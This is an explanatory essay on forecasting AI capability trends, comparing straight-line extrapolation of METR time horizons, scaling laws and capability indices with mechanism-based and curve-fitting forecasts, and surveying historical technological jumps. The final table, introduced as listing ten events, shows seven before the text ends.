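# Predicting non-linear trends in AI capability and risk: mechanisms compared with straight-line extrapolation

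## Straight lines, bends, jumps and mechanisms

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) usually fit a straight line to measurements of past systems and extend it into the future. This extrapolation takes little work and needs no theory of why the systems improve, but it can't show when the trend will change course. Can a forecaster who knows what produces a trend foresee such a change, and have forecasts built on that knowledge been more accurate than straight-line extrapolation? These questions apply to dangerous behaviour as well as to useful abilities. A late warning does more harm when the behaviour is dangerous, because a developer who learns of a sudden change only afterwards has had no time to prepare.

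Most of the evidence concerns large language models, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train one by having it predict the next word in a huge amount of text and adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. The trained model can answer questions, write code or, with software tools attached, carry out a whole task as an "agent".

### The axis decides what is straight

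METR, a research non-profit, measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is roughly how long humans take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 seconds and its much later model o3 at about 110 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4, which came between them, at 4 minutes.

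| Model | Released | Horizon (plain axis) | Doublings since GPT-2 (logarithmic axis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | early 2019 | 2 seconds | 0 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 240 seconds | 6.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 6,600 seconds | 11.7 |

On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts added. GPT-2 and GPT-4 both lie near the bottom of the chart, and o3 is far above them. On a logarithmic axis, every doubling takes up the same height, and the three points lie near a straight line.

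The choice of axis can change a forecast greatly. Suppose a forecaster in March 2023 had known the first two values, although METR did not introduce the measure until two years later. A straight line on the plain axis adds about a minute a year and gives 6 minutes for April 2025. A straight line on the logarithmic axis is exponential growth with a constant doubling time, here seven months, and gives about 46 minutes. The measured value was 110 minutes, about eighteen times the first forecast. Both forecasts are "linear", so the word is ambiguous unless the forecaster names the axis.

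A trend can depart from a straight line by jumping or bending. Suppose a quantity doubles every year and has gone 1, 2, 4, 8. The straight line on a logarithmic axis continues 16, 32, 64. A jump is a sudden change in level much larger than the past trend implies. If the quantity goes 64, 128, 256, it has jumped and then returned to its old pace. An upward bend is a lasting rise in the trend's slope, as in 32, 128, 512, and a downward bend is a lasting fall, as in 11, 16, 23. After one new measurement of 32, nobody can tell a small jump from the start of an upward bend.

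### Compute, loss and the scaling law

The most regular trends in the field relate compute to loss. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train or run a model. Loss is the model's average error in predicting text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its loss there is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next word. A probability of one in four gives a loss of 1.39, and certainty gives a loss of zero.

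A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to compute, model size or amount of data. For compute the usual form is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

where L is the loss and C the compute. E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain with unlimited compute because nobody can predict text perfectly. A sets the size of the removable part, and the exponent a sets how fast that part shrinks. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, quote a recent fit by Microsoft AI, L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428·(C/10^22)^(−0.177). With 10^22 operations the loss is 1.124. With ten times as much compute it is 0.981, with a hundred times 0.885, and with a thousand times 0.822. Each tenfold increase removes a third of whatever loss remains above the floor of 0.696.

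These points lie on an exactly straight line if one subtracts the floor and makes both axes logarithmic, but they curve and flatten if one leaves the floor in. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) refits the published losses of GPT-4 and its smaller relatives, and finds an exponent of 0.067 without a floor and 0.120 with one. The fit with a floor is nearly perfect, while the fit without one visibly misses the data.

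The exponents are small. In the original compute law, the exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by only about 11%. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the law became influential because it held over many orders of magnitude, which lets a developer train small models and forecast the performance of a large one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes such a forecast. Shortly after the training run began, and without looking at partial results, the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Not every developer should expect this accuracy, however. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce and those based on small models unreliable.

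People mostly care about downstream tasks, such as answering questions or repairing software, rather than loss. They measure performance on these tasks with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. Much of the difficulty in prediction comes from going from loss to benchmark scores. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success on most of a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But on a task called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was sound regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had got worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the decline. A straight line through the earlier models' scores would have predicted that GPT-4 would do even worse.

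### Time horizons and capabilities indices

Models soon solve nearly everything in any single benchmark, which then becomes little use for measuring further progress. Forecasters who want a long trend therefore need a measure that stays useful for longer than any one test, and they mostly use one of two.

The first is the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task in a collection, mostly of software work, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent on each task several times. Kwa and colleagues fit the results with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

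p = σ(β·(log h − log t)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. With β at 0.6 and logarithms to base 2, an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about twelve minutes, which is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' finding that horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than those at 50%.

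A two-hour horizon describes how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies between tasks of the same length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its collection of tasks is limited. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

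The axis itself has a subtler problem. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the horizon is a statistical estimate, not a physical quantity like the carbon dioxide in the air. When they re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks, they found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, a task's length is only weakly related to how hard it is for an AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on a logarithmic chart. The stretch from GPT-4 to o3 in the table above spans this range, so some of o3's lead over the 46-minute forecast may come from how the horizon is measured.

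The other long-lived measure is a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The research group Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who took different tests. Each model gets a capability C, each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is σ(α·(C − D)). Epoch AI fits all these numbers together, then sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The slope determines how sharply a benchmark score rises as capability increases. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but when a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

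An index has no natural unit. The forum essay *General capability* compares it to IQ, where the steps from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130 are equal only because of how the scale was built. Still, the index and the time horizon agree fairly well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that an earlier version of the index follows the logarithm of the time horizon, so linear growth in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon.

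Ho and colleagues also used the index to look for a bend by fitting two straight lines with one break between them. The best break fell in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 points a year, a factor of 1.95. But when they ran the same procedure on artificial data that contained no acceleration, they still found one 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI also acknowledges that a real acceleration might be gradual, with no single break to find.

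### When a mechanism is more than a curve

A forecaster who expects a trend to depart from a straight line may claim that a change will come, when it will come, or how large it will be. Evidence for one of these claims can be useless for the others. Ho and colleagues, for instance, warn that slower growth in compute could bend their extrapolated trend downward, and that AI systems that help with AI research could bend it upward, but they don't give a date or size for either change. Without those details, the warning is almost impossible to get wrong, but it also cannot compete with a straight line, which gives a number for every date.

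When a forecast uses a curve that turns, the turn comes almost entirely from the choice of curve, so drawing one does not solve the problem. A hyperbola goes to infinity at a definite date and a sigmoid flattens at a ceiling, and people can easily find an explanation for either. METR considered such curves for its own data and kept the exponential, partly because the left half of a sigmoid looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings.

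A mechanism is a stated causal process whose parts researchers can measure separately from the trend it is meant to explain. This lets them find out that the mechanism is wrong before the trend changes.

The original paper on scaling laws for language models, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), predicted that its own trend would break. According to the paper, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger, which leaves room for only about twice as much text. The paper gave one formula for the loss that a given amount of compute can reach and another for the loss that a given amount of text permits. Because text grows so much more slowly than compute, the first formula eventually predicts a lower loss than the second allows, so the trend had to break before the two curves crossed. Kaplan and colleagues warned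 that the crossing point was highly sensitive to the exact exponents. The crossing also does not determine how steep the trend would be afterwards.

Researchers found that this mechanism was wrong by testing one of its parts, without waiting for the loss curve to turn. *Deep Learning for Physicists* reports that a later team repeated the analysis with larger models and a more careful set-up, and found that when model size doubles, the amount of text should double too. Text then grows much faster with compute than the 2020 fits implied, which removes the main premise of the predicted crossing.

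### Two views of extrapolation

How far should a forecaster trust the line in the first place? Steinhardt (2022), in *More Is Different for AI*, gives an answer in two halves that seem at first to conflict. The title of this series of essays comes from the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in 1972 that changes in quantity can produce unexpected changes in kind. A little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it, packed densely, starts a nuclear reaction. Steinhardt calls any qualitative change that results from greater scale "emergence", whether it is sharp or gradual. (An emergent ability, in the narrower sense common in work on language models, is one that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that nobody would have foreseen by extending the smaller models' scores.)

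Steinhardt gives four examples from machine learning. By about 1995, cheap storage had made it practical for programs to learn from data, and deep neural networks followed around 2015. The other two are models that pick up a task from a few examples (2020) and "grokking" (2021), in which a network suddenly succeeds on new problems long after it has mastered its training examples. He argues from these that pure trend extrapolation undermines itself, because one of the trends is that surprises are becoming more frequent, so a consistent extrapolator should expect other trends to break. His evidence is only four events, and he concedes that selection and recency probably affect the list. Even if the argument is right, it supports only the claim that changes will come, and gives no way to predict which trends will break or when.

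The other half is that empirical findings often generalise surprisingly far. In 2013 researchers discovered adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that make a neural network err. Methods of building and using networks have changed greatly since then, but as far as Steinhardt knew when he wrote, every network was still vulnerable. The two halves are compatible because a finding can still hold after a qualitative change if its cause remains. He thinks the cause often becomes obvious only in hindsight, which is a problem for forecasters.

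Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, considers extrapolation the more reliable guide to the rate of progress on tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks that AI cannot do at all, or does very poorly, he prefers first-principles reasoning about how hard the task is and what resources it requires. A line fitted to a score stuck near zero is almost flat, so it may put success decades or centuries away. Erdil's evidence includes a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do, which omits programming, mathematics and image generation. This evidence counts against the assumption that future AI will be present AI with improvements. It is weaker evidence against fitting lines to a measured quantity, because most of the historical failures he cites concern which tasks AI would take on, not how fast a score would rise.

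Erdil's own alternative starts from the human brain. If the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, then a person of thirty, who has lived for about a billion seconds, has used about 10^24 operations to learn everything they know. The largest AI training runs had passed that figure about two years before Erdil wrote. On this account, AI developers still lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one, and physical limits imply that it took fewer than 10^45 operations to do so. Erdil estimates that developers had so far used between 10^26 and 10^30 operations, and he expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. Counting from 10^30, that growth covers three of the fifteen orders of magnitude left before 10^45. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any of the fifteen, developers have a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors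 in the reasoning, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks this is too low, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

Some of these inputs meet the test for a mechanism, since neuroscientists can estimate the brain's operations without looking at any AI trend. The even spread over orders of magnitude is an assumption that does not meet the test, and the 10% depends heavily on it. The estimate covers one large change by one date and does not help predict next year's benchmark scores, for which Erdil would use the line.

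## Straight-line extrapolation and its record

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against the model's release date. It then draws the straight line that makes the squared vertical gaps between the line and the points add up to as little as possible:

log₂ h = a + b·d

Here h is the horizon and d the date. The slope b is the number of doublings per unit of time, so the doubling time T is 1/b. To extend the line, a forecaster starts from a horizon h₀ and computes the horizon after a further time s:

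h = h₀·2^(s/T)

Errors in the doubling time, T, compound because T is in the exponent. In January 2026 METR estimated that the time horizon of models released since 2023 doubles every 131 days, with an error range of 107 to 161. At 131 days the horizon grows 6.9-fold in a year, but the error range allows for growth between 4.8-fold and 10.6-fold. Over two years, that widens to between 23-fold and 113-fold.

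An error in the doubling time T affects forecasts of dates much less than forecasts of the horizon, because the time needed to reach a given horizon is proportional to T. Kwa and colleagues forecast in March 2025 that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month. The best model they had tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 56 minutes, which is seven and a half doublings short of a working month of 167 hours. The horizon would reach a working month in mid-2029 if it doubled every seven months, and in August 2027 if it doubled every four. These dates are less than two years apart, but the horizons forecast for mid-2029 differ about fiftyfold.

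### The doubling time and its revisions

The March 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the revision of January 2026, enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31. METR then measured 14 of its 33 models again. The result depends on which models go into the fit:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
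|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row barely changes, partly because METR could not retest the oldest models and reused their old estimates. In the rows below, growth is faster the later the fit begins. Changing the tasks cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and that the quantity it measures has therefore changed a little.

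On the original tasks, the error ranges for the fits since 2019 and since 2023 overlap widely, so a forecaster could not be confident that the trend had bent. The revised tasks make an upward bend look much more likely. In the update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, and the update added tasks that are more open-ended or take people far longer than the original ones.

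METR measures a task's length by the time people take to complete it. It treats that time as exactly known, although it often rests on a handful of attempts and for some tasks is an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. Including people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

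Both findings follow from plotting the horizon on a logarithmic scale. If every human time is too short by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the line is lower but has the same slope. Only an error that differs between short and long tasks can change the slope. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises but that the available data could not test. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short, and the horizon would be growing faster than measured. Errors in METR's estimates could have the opposite effect, because it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. The measured horizon doubled six and a half times from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. If the estimates made the long tasks look twice as long as they are, one of those doublings is spurious, and the true doubling time is about 18% longer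 than measured.

The weak link between human time and difficulty for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes could also produce a false bend. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for it, their horizons predicted held-out results better than METR's. Leading models crossed this stretch at about the time the trend seems to speed up: GPT-4o, released in May 2024, has a horizon of 5 to 10 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, about an hour. Some of the apparent acceleration is probably an effect of this. It doesn't look like all of it, because growth stayed fast once models were past the half-hour mark. On the revised tasks the horizon went from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling every 113 days. (Starting from o3, two months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gives 158 days, which shows how much a two-point estimate depends on the points.)

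Epoch AI also found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability around the time of the first reasoning models in 2024, though it warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Ho and colleagues' search for breaks often found one in data that had none, so agreement between several measures is stronger evidence of a real acceleration than a break in one. But these measures are not independent, because they overlap in what they test, mainly programming and mathematics.

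### The long line or the recent one

A forecaster who suspects that a trend has changed can discard the older data and fit a line to only the recent models, but the slope will be less certain. If models are released at an even pace and scatter equally around the line, the slope's uncertainty is proportional to the length of the time window to the power −1.5. Halving the window therefore multiplies the uncertainty by about 2.8, and cutting it to a third multiplies it by about five. A line fitted to all the data is more stable but wrong if the trend has changed, while a line fitted to recent data reflects a change sooner but is more easily shifted by chance variation.

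METR's later measurements allow a small back-test, a comparison of what happened with a forecast that uses only data available at an earlier date. Besides the seven-month figure, Kwa and colleagues noted in March 2025 that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, though that estimate was based on only six models. Both lines below start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56-minute time horizon in February 2025.

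| Model | Released | Seven-month line | Four-month line | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.3 hours | 4.4 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.9 hours | 6.7 hours | about 12 hours |

The recent line did far better, but three models from one series are limited evidence, and the last measurement comes from the revised tasks and is very uncertain. The comparison also benefits from hindsight, because nobody in early 2025 could know that the six recent models marked a lasting change.

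Some people forecast still faster growth. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonably compelling arguments that developers would greatly scale up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and that progress in 2025 would be very fast, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but without very large jumps. In this case, the forecast based on causes was too high, while extrapolating from a four-month doubling time gave almost exactly the right answer.

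*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, weighed the same two lines on 14 January 2026. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth might be faster than the long trend, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

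That was a small adjustment. Starting from METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 at the time, the line through all models reaches 20 hours at the end of 2026, the line since 2023 reaches 26 and the line since 2024 reaches 62. On the revised tasks METR published two weeks after the forecast, the same lines reach about 22, 45 and 124 hours. The choice of which years to fit therefore mattered far more than anything else in the forecast, and Cotra had stayed close to the line through all models.

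In February METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. One more doubling would reach Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year, with ten months left. Cotra withdrew the forecast and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

On its own, the new estimate was weak evidence for such a large revision. Its error range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and on the revised tasks the three lines gave horizons of 7, 8 and 9 hours for that month, all well inside the range. Understanding AI, a newsletter, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra had stronger evidence from the results on individual tasks. The essay, which Planned Obsolescence also published as *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks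 longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Outside METR's collection, agents had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

Nobody can score the original forecast exactly, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours on those tasks unreliable. An indirect estimate suggests that Cotra's revision was about right. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converts capabilities-index scores into time horizons and gets 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models as of 1 September. Horizons at 50% success have usually been four to six times longer, so the equivalent would be 107 to 160 hours. Because this estimate relies on two conversions, it is weak evidence for anything more than that 24 hours was too low.

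Naam made the calculation to attack the trend. OpenAI and Google have published estimates of how long a task their models can handle in the companies' own work. The 26.7-hour figure is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which puts those estimates at about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated METR trend.

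A gap in level is expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer. METR itself expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude, and it has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Slower growth would be a bigger problem for extrapolation than a lower level. METR's earlier comparison of several fields found different levels but similar exponential trends, which gave forecasters some reason to apply the growth rate from one kind of work to another. A few months of data from one company are too little to show whether this works for messy research tasks. The November update adds to the doubt, because METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and, according to Newsroom America, its staff found none of them useful. The recent trend line has predicted results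 well on tasks like METR's, but nobody has shown that it does equally well for work in general.

### Why a fitted curve cannot locate a bend

Extending the recent line is a way of reacting to a bend that has already happened. Could a forecaster find the next one by fitting a curve that turns? The usual candidate is the sigmoid. With x as the time from its midpoint, or inflection point, it is

σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

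and the exponential that it starts out as is simply eˣ. Dividing one by the other shows how far the sigmoid has fallen behind, which is 1/(1 + eˣ). The unit of x is the time constant, in which an exponential grows by a factor of 2.72. With a doubling time of 131 days, one time constant is about six months.

| Time from the inflection point | Sigmoid as a share of the exponential |
|---|---|
| 12 months before | 88% |
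| 6 months before | 73% |
| At the inflection point | 50% |
| 6 months after | 27% |
| 12 months after | 12% |

A year before the inflection point, the sigmoid and the exponential differ by 12%. At the inflection point, the sigmoid's growth has slowed to half its original rate and only one doubling remains before the ceiling, but the sigmoid is only a factor of two below the exponential. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729, so the true horizon could be half the estimate or twice it. Combining several models reduces this uncertainty less than independent measurements would, because METR tests the models on the same tasks and their errors are related. A forecaster would probably not recognise the slowdown until some months after the inflection point, when most of the growth was over.

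METR rejected a sigmoid for its data because its own fit put the inflection point far in the future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's data for the 15 models it had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. Their fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the horizon itself. For example, a curve might put GPT-4's horizon at twice the measured 5.4 minutes and miss GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 10%. In minutes, the squared errors are 29 and 299, so the error on the newer model counts about ten times as much. In logarithms, the error on GPT-4 counts about fifty times as much as the other. A fit to plain minutes therefore follows the last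 few models and almost ignores the years when horizons were short.

Those models happened to come out during a period of slower growth. On the original tasks, the horizon rose from 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, a doubling time of about eight months. On a linear axis, this looks like a nearly straight line after a steep climb, which is also the shape of the middle of a sigmoid. The sigmoid therefore fits better by the measure Ge and colleagues report. Its mean squared error in the horizon is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which means typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But METR had not chosen its exponential to minimise that error, and Ge and colleagues say the comparison is not fair.

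They also offer a reason for the slowdown. In their second model a system's horizon is the product of a base ability and a boost from "reasoning", meaning training to work through a problem in steps before answering:

h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d))

Here b is the base ability and r is the reasoning ability (set to zero for models without it). Both are sigmoids in the release date d, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their weights. In this model, base ability was levelling off when reasoning arrived and kept the total rising. The fit puts the inflection points at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. After the second date, the model implies that growth tapers off unless developers find something new of comparable size.

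Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version of the model, a product of k equal sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, all k factors grow exponentially, so the logarithm of the product rises with slope k. The slope then falls by about one each time a factor levels off, so with three factors it goes from roughly 3 to 2, 1 and finally 0. The simplified model can therefore bend only downward on a logarithmic axis, whereas METR's trend had bent upward. The fitted version can speed up because reasoning switches on partway through.

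This account resembles a mechanism but does not yet meet the definition, because Ge and colleagues estimate both abilities from the same 15 horizons they are meant to explain. A researcher could measure the base ability separately, by testing new models with reasoning turned off, to check whether it has levelled off.

Later models refuted the single sigmoid. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. Near that point, around June 2025, leading models had horizons of roughly 95 to 110 minutes, and the fitted curve passes close to the data, so the ceiling should lie between three and four hours. METR published an estimate of 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper appeared, but the paper did not include that model among its 15. The estimate's error range began below two hours, so it did not refute the curve on its own. The range for Claude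 Opus 4.6, released in the same week as the paper, began at 5.3 hours, above the ceiling.

The two-part model is harder to judge because its forecast stays close to METR's seven-month exponential until about July 2026. The result for Opus 4.6 was far above both forecasts, so it could not favour either. Later results can distinguish them, because the exponential keeps climbing while the two-part model levels off. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found continued fast growth, which counts against the levelling off, at least on tasks of this kind.

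Ge and colleagues were modest about what they could show. They tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, their models have more adjustable numbers than METR's, and they had no independent support for multiplying the two abilities. They considered continued exponential growth plausible and said they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one. Their curve failed, but their narrower claim still holds. A sigmoid with an inflection point in 2027 would fit the present data about as well as an exponential does, and the horizons alone cannot rule it out.

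A more flexible curve does not solve this. The most general one in common use is the "broken neural scaling law", which Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed in 2022. It joins several power laws end to end with smooth bends between them:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

Here y is the error or score, x is the compute, model size or amount of data, and ∏ multiplies together the brackets for all the breaks. Without any breaks, this is the ordinary scaling law with a floor a. Each break adds three numbers: its position dᵢ, the change in slope cᵢ, and fᵢ, which sets how gradual the change is. When x is far below dᵢ, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and has no effect. Once x is far above dᵢ, the slope has changed by cᵢ. Caballero and colleagues reported that this form extrapolated considerably better than the alternatives across a large set of machine-learning tasks.

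A curve that allows for breaks can predict one only if the coming break already affects the data. Suppose a break changes the slope by one. If the break is gradual, with f = 1, the curve departs from the old line by 1% when x is a hundredth of the way to the break, and by 9% at a tenth of the way. Careful measurements could detect that. If the break is sharp, with f = 0.1, the departure at a tenth of the way is about one part in a hundred billion, and it doesn't reach 1% until x is 80% of the way there. Until then, the data are almost the same wherever the break lies ahead, or if there is no break. Fitting the extra parameters also requires more data. A curve with two breaks has nine parameters, and Ge and colleagues had 15 models to fit.

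### How long an unexplained trend should last

A forecaster who cannot predict when a trend will next bend might still put a probability on it. The blogger Scott Alexander proposes a way to do so in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a reply to people who dismiss AI forecasts by saying that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid. Alexander agrees that exponentials eventually flatten, but objects that forecasters keep expecting the flattening to start just when they happen to be looking. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off, and official forecasters repeatedly projected that growth in solar power would stall, but both trends continued. Alexander ranks Ge and colleagues' sigmoid first among such mistakes.

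The best remedy, in Alexander's view, is to understand the process that generates the trend, as epidemiologists do when they forecast an outbreak from how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. For a trend that nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's law: expect it to last about as long again as it has lasted already. Suppose an observer comes upon a trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend that is t years old will last at least s more years if that share is below t/(t + s), so

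P(at least s more years) = t/(t + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made the trend seven years old. The chance that it lasts another two years is 7/9, or 78%.

The 22% looks more solid than it is. Alexander describes the rule both as what happens "on average" and as a median, and these give different answers. The formula above belongs to a family called Pareto distributions, in which the chance of lasting is (t/(t + s))^k. With k = 1 the median remaining life is seven years, but the average is infinite, because a few trends last enormously long. For the average remaining life to be seven years, k must be 2, and the chance of an end within two years is then 40%. (Alexander admits to not knowing what assuming a Pareto distribution even means for AI.)

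The starting date matters even more. Alexander also considers dating the trend from 2017, which lowers the 22% to 18%. But his rule uses the time since the trend last changed shape, which METR's measurements suggest was around 2024. The rule gives a two-year-old trend a 50% chance of changing again within two years. It therefore depends on a date that observers tend to learn late. In March 2025, the seven-month doubling trend looked six years old, so the rule would have given it an 86% chance of lasting another year, although it had probably already changed.

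The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People study the AI trend because it has already run long enough to become famous, and they argue about its end most when the money or data behind it seem to be running short. Either could make the present unusually late in the trend, though neither shows that it is.

Alexander uses the rule mainly to put the burden of proof on anyone who expects AI progress to stop before some alarming level. He asks them to either present a model of the process or explain why the default does not apply. This is reasonable whichever percentage one prefers. But the percentage is the chance that the trend changes in either direction, and the only change METR's measurements suggest so far was an acceleration.

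## Jumps in other fields and whether they could be foreseen

AI trends cover too few years to show how often a trend jumps or whether anyone can see the jump coming, but many other technologies have longer records. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last revised 2020) examines 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs, to judge whether AI is likely to jump on its way to human-level ability. Grace (2020) reviews the results in *Discontinuous progress in history*, which gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another.

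### Jumps measured in years

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years early the new value arrived. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year, so that a straight line puts it at 610 today. If an invention takes it to 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years and is 95 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts calls a jump of 100 years or more "large". It calls a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new value, which is a matter of judgement. Ten events produced a jump that was both:

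| Event | Date | What jumped | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
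| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
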